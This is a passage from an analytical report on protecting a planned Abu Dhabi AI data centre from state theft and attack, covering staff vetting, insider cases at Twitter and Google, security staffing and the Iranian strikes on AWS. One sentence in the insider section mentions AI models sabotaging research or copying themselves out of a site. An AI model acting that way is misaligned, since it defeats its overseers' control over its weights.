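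Manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a chip's design, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the work to take years. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The GB300 was already on the market when the draft came out, so the first phase of Stargate UAE will lack these features. The operators could get them when they next replace the chips, if they can find an accelerator that has them.

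## Insiders: vetting and watching the people who work on the site

Shielding and encryption offer little protection against someone whose job is to open the rack. The insider threat is the danger that people with legitimate access will misuse it, for example because someone has bribed or threatened them. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as insiders if they try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site, but the first draft of the SL5 standard has no measures specific to this threat.

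### Who can reach what

| Group | What they can usually reach | What they could do for a hostile service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Weights, code and research results, often remotely | Copy documents, or approve a harmful program |
| Operator staff | Servers, networks and management tools | Change settings, or lend someone an account |
| Equipment vendors' engineers | The inside of the machines they repair | Fit an altered part or load altered firmware |
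| Local technicians | Racks, cables, drives and cooling equipment | Attach a device, or take out a drive |
| Guards | Doors, cameras and visitor lists | Let someone in and leave it out of the log |
| Cleaners | Offices and corridors, often at night | Photograph screens and notes |
| Builders | Walls, ducts and cable routes before anyone closes them up | Hide a device, or pass on the layout |

The developer's engineers may be able to read more than anyone in the building without visiting the country. A host state that wants research secrets might therefore do better to recruit someone in California than someone in Abu Dhabi. The other groups are more useful to it in combination. For example, a guard who can switch off the cameras needs a technician to identify the right rack, and together they could get a stranger to it. An operator that assesses each job only by the access it gives will underestimate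 this risk.

The partners in Stargate UAE have not announced who will employ the technicians there, so it is also unclear which company would vet them.

### What vetting checks, and why it weakens abroad

Vetting is meant to establish whether people are who they claim to be, and whether anything in their lives could be used to pressure them. An investigator checks identity documents, criminal and employment records, debts and foreign contacts, and may interview former colleagues. The US government matches the depth of the investigation to the position. It also enrols people in most positions in continuous vetting, which routinely looks for new information, as the *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains. Before continuous vetting, people with clearances typically went five to ten years between in-depth reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

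Much of the vetting depends on records that other governments hold. A Pakistani technician who worked in Qatar before moving to Abu Dhabi has records in three countries. A company can ask him for police certificates, but it can't see the files behind them, and a state that had recruited him could issue a clean certificate. Roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, so vetting a single shift could require enquiries in a dozen countries.

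The host government could fill many of the gaps, because it has the visa files, border records and police reports. Its help would be valuable in finding someone recruited by Iran or China, but not someone it had recruited itself. If it obtained the operator's vetting files, it could also use them to choose whom to approach, since they list people's debts and family troubles. Hackers have stolen such files before, including the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people in a theft the US government disclosed in 2015. An operator should probably keep its vetting files out of the host country.

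The host can also put pressure on workers who have nothing to hide. Most foreign workers in the UAE have residence permits that depend on their jobs, and the state can cancel a permit. A technician asked for a small favour by a security officer may therefore feel he has to agree, even if the officer never mentions the permit. The technician's own government may be able to pressure his parents at home, while an Emirati employee's whole family probably lives under the host's authority. American clearance rules treat close relatives abroad as a possible source of pressure even when the applicant has done nothing wrong.

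Labour law can also limit the operator's choice of staff. The UAE requires larger private companies to raise the share of Emiratis in their skilled jobs, with a target of 10% by the end of 2026, although free zones generally have their own rules. Its labour law forbids discrimination by national origin but allows measures that favour Emiratis. An operator might therefore have to hire people it can't fully check. If it dismissed one of them because of American intelligence, it might be unable to tell a local court why.

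### The Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

In 2013 Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. An appeals court opinion, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describes how a Saudi contact cultivated him. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco offices and met Bader Binasaker, a close associate of Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Binasaker first asked for help verifying the prince's account, an ordinary request for someone in Abouammo's job. That December he gave Abouammo a luxury watch in London, and they discussed an anonymous critic of the royal family who posted as @mujtahidd.

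Over the next few months, Abouammo repeatedly looked up the critic in an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Binasaker wired him $300,000 in three payments, two of them after Abouammo had left Twitter in May 2015. Investigators never recovered the pair's WhatsApp messages, so the evidence that Abouammo passed the details on is circumstantial.

A Saudi colleague, Ali Alzabarah, repeatedly opened the same account after he met Binasaker in May 2015. Late that year, Twitter reportedly received a warning that Saudi operatives had groomed him. The day after managers confronted him, he left the United States and resigned by email on the way, according to the complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then found work at the prince's foundation. Prosecutors charged him in 2019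 but believed he was in Saudi Arabia.

FBI agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He claimed Binasaker had paid him for consulting, then went upstairs and made a false invoice while they waited. A jury convicted him on six counts in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentence. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction over the invoice, because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)). His convictions for fraud and acting as an unregistered Saudi agent still stood, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Rules Falsification Trials Must Be Held*.

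Neither man worked in a data centre, and a phone number is much easier to pass on than a terabyte of weights, so the case is weak evidence about whether a bribed technician could steal a model. But people close to the government of an American partner did recruit staff inside an American company, for very little money compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Twitter's records of every lookup helped to convict Abouammo years later but did not stop him at the time.

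A similar case at a site abroad would be harder to investigate. If Alzabarah had worked in Riyadh, he would not have needed to flee, and the FBI could not have questioned anyone there without Saudi permission.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files included descriptions of Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Meanwhile, Ding negotiated to become chief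 technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

His methods were simple. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

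Google detected the theft itself and reported it, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. But detection was slow. According to the indictment, Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and accepted Ding's assurance that he had deleted the files. It searched his earlier activity and found the year of uploads only after learning, later that month, that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing.

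A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

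The case is poor evidence of Chinese state espionage and no evidence about the theft of weights, but it does show that a cap on outgoing data would do little to protect research secrets. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, which would take less than a minute to send at one megabit per second. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went unnoticed for more than a year. A thief advised by an intelligence service would probably have been more careful.

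Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably not have helped either, because he began copying files three years later, when a start-up was trying to recruit him.

### Sensitivity levels, the two-person rule and monitoring

To catch such changes, the SL5 standard calls for vetting people repeatedly. It sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

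| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper checks, repeated more often as the level rises | The same |
| SenL-3 | Deeper again | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, and two-person approval |
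| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Ding's uploads lasted about 12 months. If his rescreening date had been random, a check every 18 months would have had about a 67% chance of falling within that period, and a check every 13 months about 92%. The check would still have had to uncover his dealings with the start-ups, which he could have left off the form. But under the SenL-3 rules, hiding a second job would itself have been a breach, so Google could have acted on that without proving a theft.

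The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, partly because private vetting may miss a well-prepared spy. It suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. Suppose a site has 50 custodians, and each has a 1% chance of working for a hostile service, independently of the others. The chance that both members of a random pair work for one is one in 10,000. But the chance that at least two of the 50 do is about 9%, and they may try to get onto the same shift. The operator can make that harder by assigning pairs at random and at short notice. It can do less about a host government that pressures many custodians at once, because their chances of being compromised are then no longer independent.

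Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to close scrutiny of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems. An insider threat team includes security, legal and personnel staff, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. The personnel staff matter because conflicts at work precede some insider crimes. At Twitter, requiring staff to enter a reason for each lookup might have made Abouammo's searches stand out, though his job would have given him some plausible excuses.

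Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether all this monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. They also leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A later version of the text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, suggests that a company could either use the five levels without government participation or form a partnership in which the government investigates and approves staff. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include work on personnel security.

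Neither route solves the problem of local staff. US security clearances are generally only for American citizens, and a private company vetting people abroad faces the gaps in records described above. The draft lists screening standards for non-US citizens and international offices as another open question. Until someone answers it, an operator's safest course is to escort anyone it can't fully vet whenever they work near the weights. That would take many escorts, who must hold the highest clearance and are likely to be scarce.

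### Suspicion by nationality

An operator could exclude everyone from certain countries, but critics object that this punishes people for their birthplace and drives away talent. That is a serious loss when many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born in China. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics accused it of racial profiling.

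Nationality is a partial guide to risk. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and a government can usually reach its own citizens' relatives more easily than other people's. The general NIST text that the SL5 draft reproduces also mentions citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers. A ban on Saudi and Chinese citizens would have kept out Alzabarah and Ding. But it would have missed Abouammo, and the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

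Such bans are also inefficient. If one of 300 technicians from a particular country is a spy, excluding them all turns away 299 innocent people, and a hostile intelligence service can look for a recruit with a different passport. In Abu Dhabi, a ban meant to keep out the host government's agents would have to cover Emiratis, which the government would be very unlikely to accept.

Basing controls on access avoids much of this. Everyone who can reach a decryption key goes through the same interviews and works under the same two-person rule, wherever they come from. The burden is still uneven, because questions about foreign relatives mostly affect immigrants, and someone from a country with unreliable records may never qualify for the highest level. That seems justified for the few people who guard the weights, provided the company looks at each person's actual exposure to pressure. An American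 whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California.

The company could also reduce that exposure by promising legal help and a job in another country to anyone who reports an approach by an intelligence service. Otherwise, a technician whose visa depends on his job has good reason to keep quiet.

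## The shortage of people who can defend against state attackers

Cleared escorts, search teams and custodians are hard to recruit, and some data centres already pay outside specialists to find their weaknesses. The Information describes one such test in the American South. A consultant slipped through a gap in the barbed-wire fence, changed his clothes in case guards had seen him on camera, and was not caught. The guards did stop his colleague, who had chatted to some smokers outside and tried to follow them in. One test is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because far more guards have seen someone try to follow staff through a door than have dealt with an intruder who plans around the cameras.

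### What an ordinary security team lacks

Guards are useful against thieves and protesters, and a company's cyber-security staff mostly deal with criminals who attack remotely. A hostile state can also recruit a technician, alter a circuit board or hide a transmitter in a wall. Countering these attacks takes skills few companies have needed.

| Skill | Work at a data centre | Where people mostly learn it | When the site needs it |
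|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-intelligence | Recognise and frustrate attempts to recruit staff | Intelligence and security services | All the time |
| Technical searches | Look for hidden devices in walls, ducts and furniture | Intelligence and diplomatic security services | During construction, after repairs, and at intervals |
| Hardware forensics | Take equipment apart and compare it with a trusted sample | Chip makers and government laboratories | At each delivery |
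| Emanations testing | Measure the signals that escape from a room or rack | Military and intelligence agencies, and their contractors | Before opening, and after any change to the shielding |
| Control-system security | Check the controllers for power and cooling | Utilities and factories | During installation, and after each software change |
| Experience of state operations | Predict how a foreign service would attack the site | Intelligence services and special forces | At the design stage, and in regular tests |

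Control-system security is probably the easiest of these skills to hire for, because power companies and refineries need it too. Emanations testing may be the hardest, because a commercial tester can measure the signals that leak from a rack but may not know how faint a signal a foreign intelligence service can use.

Harris and Harris argue that only the American intelligence and national security agencies, with help from industry, can judge that threat. They saw a demonstration in which an attacker worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. They think some states may be able to extract weights directly from such signals. Public experiments suggest this would be extremely difficult, and the passage that might support the claim is redacted.

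### What practitioners told Gladstone AI

The former operatives Harris and Harris interviewed thought poorly of the AI industry's defences. One said that AI companies had money, but not for security, and "people who are smart, but not on this topic". He thought the government could secure a large AI cluster, though he knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. A former officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that even people who understood cyber security and had read RAND's report underestimated how hard SL5 would be to achieve.

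A security expert who often works with AI companies estimated that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". A company that started when Gladstone published this estimate in April 2025 could have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The expert thought moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

These opinions come from a few unnamed specialists, who may overrate the importance of their own trade. But the visit to a working data centre gave their views some support. The former special forces operators quickly spotted a cheap way to disable the site for months, a method the authors had not seen in any widely cited assessment.

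Intelligence officials also said that states often train or support criminal gangs and terrorist groups. A company aiming only for SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders, may therefore need some of the same specialists as one aiming for SL5.

### People with clearances

The United States had about 5.4 million people eligible for classified information or a sensitive post in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 1.3 million people held Top Secret clearances that year, according to ClearanceJobs' *how many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022). The recruitment site says demand for cleared staff had outpaced supply for five years, though it makes money from that demand.

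These totals include payroll clerks as well as engineers who can find a transmitter in a concrete beam. A clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, whether or not they can defend a data centre.

An AI company can't apply for security clearances just to protect its own model, because the US government grants them to people who need classified information for government work. The company would have to hire people who already have clearances, take on government work that requires them, or persuade the government to change the rules.

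A new Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee took an average of 243 days in mid-2026, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

Official figures often leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which makes investigations look faster. Measured this way, the average investigation for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, had fallen from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. If the 60-day and 97-day averages described the same group of people, the slowest tenth would have taken about 430 days each, but the groups differ somewhat, so this is a rough estimate. The slow cases probably include many people who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, and these people often have the languages and experience that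 a foreign site needs.

The improvement may not last. The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter ending in June. Part of the increase came from continuous vetting, which produces alerts that someone has to investigate. Older comparisons are also unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timing statistics it checked were wrong, and that much of the data reported for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

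### The service that protects American embassies

The State Department's Diplomatic Security Service is probably the closest existing model for a workforce that protects sensitive American sites abroad. It has more than 2,500 Foreign Service employees, including special agents, engineers, technicians and couriers, according to Axios' *The under-the-radar federal agency that protects American diplomats* (2024). The State Department's *Bureau of Diplomatic Security*, a web page archived in 2020, gives the same staff figure and lists more than 270 locations outside the United States. That averages about nine people per location, before subtracting those who work in the United States.

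GAO's *Diplomatic Security* put the wider workforce at 51,347 people in 2017. Of these, 45,870 were contractors and support staff, 3,488 were direct employees, and 1,989, including Marines, came from elsewhere in the government. The State Department relied mainly on contractors even though the whole operation cost almost $4.8 billion in the 2016 fiscal year. An AI company would probably have to do the same, and its contractors in Abu Dhabi would mostly be people the host state could pressure.

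The search specialists are a small part of this workforce. The service's security engineering officers protect staff, buildings and information from crime, terrorism and technical espionage, according to the State Department vacancy notice *Diplomatic Security Foreign Service Security Engineering Officer*. Applicants must be American citizens. In 2005 there were 114 of these officers and 69 security technical specialists, according to the Foreign Service Journal. Those 183 people were a very small group to cover embassies all over the world, though the numbers may have changed a lot since then.

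### Staffing one site, then five

A round-the-clock post needs 8,760 hours of work a year. If each person works 1,750 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, the post needs five people, or ten under a two-person rule. The table is based on 20 such posts at each site, an illustrative number that might cover escorts, guards, alarm monitors and the custodians of the weights. Its staffing figures leave out managers and vacancies.

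| | One post | One site with 20 posts | Five such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on duty | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Two people on duty | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |

If each person worked only 1,500 hours a year, five sites under the two-person rule would need about 1,170 people instead of 1,000. Even with 1,000 staff, the operator would have to replace 500 a year if people stayed for two years on average. If each replacement needed a new Top Secret clearance and getting it took 243 days, about 330 people would be waiting at any time.

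A thousand people is less than 0.1% of those with Top Secret clearances, so the country could in principle supply them. But that number equals about 40% of Diplomatic Security's Foreign Service workforce. Technical specialists would be harder to find. If just two of the 20 posts at each site needed a specialist on duty, under the two-person rule, five sites would need 100 specialists, more than half as many as the State Department had in 2005.

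Operators need fewer specialists if the specialists travel between sites. A team of four that spent two weeks at each of five sites every quarter would work 40 weeks a year, which fits within 1,750 working hours per person. The team could check only a small part of a large campus on each visit. A host government that wanted to avoid a search could also delay the team's visas, so the operator should get long-term visas before committing to the site. Escorts can't be shared between sites this way because they have to be present whenever a technician is.

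### The police and intelligence support left at home

If a data-centre company in Texas suspects that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its technicians, it can call the FBI. The FBI can watch him, get court orders for his phone and bank records, search his home and arrest him. In Abu Dhabi, American agents have no power to do any of this on their own. They can ask the Emirati authorities to help or to let them interview someone, but that would reveal their suspicions to a government that might have recruited the technician itself.

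The operator can still investigate its systems and dismiss the technician. But it can't force him to hand over his private phone or stop him from leaving the country. It also can't learn whom he meets after work without following him, which could get its staff arrested.

US intelligence agencies have fewer investigators abroad than at home, and local companies there answer to another government. American law gives the agencies more freedom to spy on foreigners abroad than on people inside the United States, but spying on a partner's security service could cause a diplomatic row if discovered. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in 2024 that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if companies built data centres abroad. This was a judgement rather than a description of a known theft, but the lack of police powers abroad is enough to make it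 reasonable.

Evidence is also harder to examine. If an operator wanted to examine a suspicious server board in the United States, as the NSA did with the bugged typewriters from Moscow, it would have to send the board through the host country's customs service, which would then know which board had aroused suspicion. The operator could hide this by shipping ordinary and suspect parts together, but that would take more time and more spare parts.

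### Project Raven

Host states also compete for the people who could defend these sites. In January 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, a secret unit in Abu Dhabi that employed more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. They helped the UAE hack into the phones and computers of militants, activists, journalists and other governments. An American contractor, CyberPoint, ran the work until an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took it over in 2016. The US Justice Department later said that DarkMatter had attracted three of the managers with higher pay and a bigger budget.

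In 2021 those three men agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle charges of breaking export-control and hacking laws, and accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances. The following year Congress barred people from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving certain intelligence jobs.

The recruits were attackers, but someone who has broken into protected networks is well placed to advise on defending them. Losing a dozen such people matters in a specialism with perhaps a few hundred, though it hardly changes the total number of clearance holders. The recruits also gave the UAE experience of how American services operate, which could help it anticipate a site's defences. An operator in Abu Dhabi should therefore ask American applicants whether they have worked for the UAE government, and check their answers.

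### Ways to enlarge the workforce

Nevo, whose work at RAND helped define the security levels, proposes a national effort lasting two to three years to make SL5 possible. It would speed up security clearances for important industry staff and set up an intelligence programme on threats to AI systems. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them through hacking, physical break-ins and deception.

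Of Nevo's proposals, pilot data centres would do the most to increase the supply of people. These small, secure sites would run finished models for government customers, train staff and test designs before anyone built a full-size version. The quarterly attacks could hinder this at first because they would need the same experts as the pilot sites. The essay doesn't estimate how many people the programme would require, and because it is about protecting American facilities, it doesn't explain how a company would staff a site in Abu Dhabi.

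Faster clearances are the part of the plan with the most evidence from 2026, but that evidence is mixed. Investigations have become quicker, but the growing backlog suggests that a surge of AI staff needing clearance could slow them again. A small priority queue for people who will work near the model weights would be more realistic than a faster system for everyone.

The history of Diplomatic Security suggests that money can't produce experienced staff quickly. After bombs destroyed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the funds it managed rose from an average of about $173 million a year to $784 million in 1999, but its direct workforce took until 2008 to double. GAO reported in the 2010 fiscal year that officers below the required grade filled 34% of Diplomatic Security's positions.

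Narrower training can be much faster. Diplomatic Security introduced a course that taught agents the spoken language they needed for their work in about ten weeks, instead of the usual 30. The share of agents who met the language requirement for their post rose from 47% in 2009 to 72% in 2016, though officials also credited a greater emphasis on language skills after the 2012 attack in Benghazi. A data-centre operator could similarly train technicians only to recognise altered versions of one server model, but it would still need an expert to write the course and examine anything the technicians found.

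Governments can also lend people. After the Benghazi attack, the United States expanded its Marine guards at embassies, the main reason that embassy staff from other parts of the government rose by 60% between 2008 and 2017. An engineer on loan from the NSA could bring knowledge that companies can't buy. But the agency would lose the engineer during the secondment, and perhaps permanently if the company then offered a much higher salary. The host country would also have to agree to American intelligence staff working on its territory, so short visits during design and testing may be easier to arrange than permanent posts.

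AI tools could relieve some of the shortage, especially in software. Models can look for flaws in code, compare firmware versions and sort through alerts far faster than people can. They could also compare X-ray images of circuit boards with those of a trusted sample. If AI cut the time needed to inspect a server from two days to half a day, the ten engineers in the earlier example would check their sample in 50 working days instead of 200. People would still have to remove, scan and replace each server, look above ceilings and talk to technicians who seem frightened.

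Attackers will use AI too, and Nevo expects them to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first. Using a model to monitor the cameras and door records also creates another insider risk, so the operator would have to limit the model's access and keep staff who could check its work.

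## Drones, missiles and sabotage

Even a fully staffed security team can't stop a missile, and an attacker who only wants to shut a site down doesn't need to enter it. Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, are the best evidence so far of what war can do to a data centre.

### The strikes on Amazon Web Services

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", which back each other up after a fire or power cut. Its UAE region has three. AWS (2026) recorded in its public status log that objects struck a data centre in one of them on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power. It advised customers to move to another zone or another region. Less than a day later, a second UAE zone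 lost power, and customers who had moved there had to move again. Within minutes of that power loss, AWS also reported trouble in a Bahrain zone.

Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires added to the damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The Stack notes that AWS first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it reported the disruption.

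AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working after the first strike. When the second zone failed, customers had great difficulty reading or writing data. They also couldn't start new virtual servers, even in the region's undamaged zone. The AWS log lists more than 100 disrupted services, including Bedrock, through which AWS offers AI models. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once. Those plans made sense for accidental fires, which rarely happen in two places on the same day, but an enemy can choose to strike several zones together.

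AWS's forecasts for the UAE region became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery within hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in the first damaged zone, and no date for restoring normal service |

The disruption was worse in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September AWS gave up on all data stored only in that region. Most customers had already left, because AWS had been urging them to move since March. In November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted, and it plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

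These were ordinary cloud data centres, but a frontier AI data centre depends on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment. Its owner would probably lose less data, since an AI developer can keep copies of its model weights at home. But the latest results of a training run in progress exist only on site until someone copies them, and the proposed cap on outgoing data would slow this copying as well as theft. Couriers could carry encrypted drives out instead, but a strike would still destroy all the training done since the last courier left.

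### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map that supposedly showed the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not yet public, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times. The location stayed secret for less than a year after the presidents unveiled the campus. It was never likely to stay secret for long, because satellites can easily see a construction site of that size.

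The Al Dhafra base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war. The base's air defences might also cover the data centre. But a missile aimed at the base could hit the data centre by mistake, and Iran could attack both in one raid.

### Why data centres are hard to protect

Thick walls can protect chips, but almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that releases it usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Large transformers and backup generators are often outside too. A strike on this equipment could take the site offline without damaging any chips. Brookings adds that data centres are costly to conceal.

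The multi-year waits for many critical components would also delay repairs, although Harris and Harris think special government powers could shorten those waits considerably. An operator could keep spare transformers, but it would have to store them off-site and guard them against tampering.

Attackers have exploited this kind of concentration before. In 2019, as CSIS notes, drones hit two Saudi oil-processing plants and disrupted nearly half the country's production. Saudi Aramco restored output within weeks, whereas AWS had not restored its UAE region after eight months. The oil industry may be a poor guide to how quickly a data centre can recover.

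An attacker can also cut a site off from its customers without damaging the site itself. In 2024, four undersea cables were cut in the Red Sea, which disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Yemen's Houthi movement denied accusations that it had cut them. A site that mostly serves users in the UAE would suffer less from such damage than one that serves Europe.

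### Gladstone's estimate of the cost of sabotage

Harris and Harris estimate that someone could disable a $2 billion data centre for more than six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. They based the estimate on their consultancy's visit to a working site. A former special forces operator who had carried out similar operations thought an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000 if the necessary parts were available. Harris and Harris then asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, and he replied, "A year? Six months at least."

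Harris and Harris blacked out the equipment and the technique, and withheld details of a second cheap attack at their sources' request. That was responsible, but outsiders can't check the estimate, which rests on two people's quick judgements. The repair time looks plausible, because AWS needed more than six months just to conclude that it could not recover one zone's data. The cost estimate is less certain because it probably leaves out planning, training and getting people into and out of the country, which could cost far more than the equipment.

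Sabotage would still be very cheap for a state. If a $2 billion facility loses its value evenly over five years, six months offline costs the owner about $200 million, roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times the estimated budget for the sabotage. Even if the full operation cost $2 million, the damage would be 100 times that amount.

The same investigation found that simple, inexpensive additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris recommend that people with experience of state sabotage test a design before construction and continue testing as the site develops. Since no site can be impenetrable, they also want defences good enough to reveal who was behind an attack, so that the threat of retaliation is credible.

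Attribution would help deter a state that wanted to avoid a war, but it would have done little to deter Iran, which openly claimed the AWS strikes when the United States was already bombing it.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The report's six unnamed sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus, according to The Straits Times. The table lists the measures under discussion, with an assessment of what each would leave exposed.

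| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several sites across the UAE | Losing all the computing power in one raid | Each individual site, and the links between them |
| Halls underground or inside mountains | Damage to the chips from drones and many missiles | Entrances, power lines and cooling equipment on the surface |
| Interceptors and electronic jamming | Attacks by small numbers of drones or missiles | The site in a large attack, or against drones that need no radio signal |
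| Blast-resistant concrete | Damage from near misses | Outdoor equipment |
| Backup power and cooling | An outage after the loss of one transformer or chiller | Backups that stand beside the main equipment |

Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than the present site, so defenders would have less warning. The protection of solid rock would probably outweigh that disadvantage. Backup power is less dependable, because firefighters at the AWS site switched off the generators as well as the mains. A second power supply therefore needs to be far enough away that a fire at the first does not affect it.

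G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. This does not necessarily contradict the sources, two of whom expected the first phase to continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and only the later phases to be spread out. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

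The two finished buildings could get interceptors and extra backup equipment, but they can't be moved underground. Redesigning the later phases would give the American companies a second chance to negotiate safeguards for the construction work before anyone signs the contracts. These safeguards would matter more if the new design involved tunnelling, because inspectors can't easily see what is behind a concrete lining.

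### What dispersal gains and costs

If an operator divides its computing power equally among n sites, a strike that destroys one site removes 1/n of the total. The table assumes that the sites are square and cover ten square miles in total, and that each has 20 posts with two people always on duty at each post, as in the earlier staffing example.

| | 1 site | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
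| Computing power lost with one site | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Total length of fence | 13 miles | 28 miles | 40 miles |
| Staff for the posts | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Links if every site connects directly to every other | 0 | 10 | 45 |

A small site might need fewer than 20 posts, and a ring of ten sites would need only ten links. But some costs would still rise with the number of sites, because each needs its own gates, alarm monitors and escorts.

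Suppose Iran makes five attacks, each with an independent 30% chance of disabling a whole site. If all the computing power is at one site, the chance of losing everything is about 83%. If it is split equally among five sites and each is attacked once, the expected loss is 30% of the computing power, and the chance of losing everything is about 0.2%. The chance of losing at least one site is still about 83%, so dispersal mainly reduces the amount lost, not the chance of a loss.

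It also spreads air defences more thinly. If that raised each attack's chance of success to 50%, the expected loss would rise to 50%. The calculation also assumes that one hit disables a whole site, which is pessimistic for a large campus unless its buildings share a vulnerable substation.

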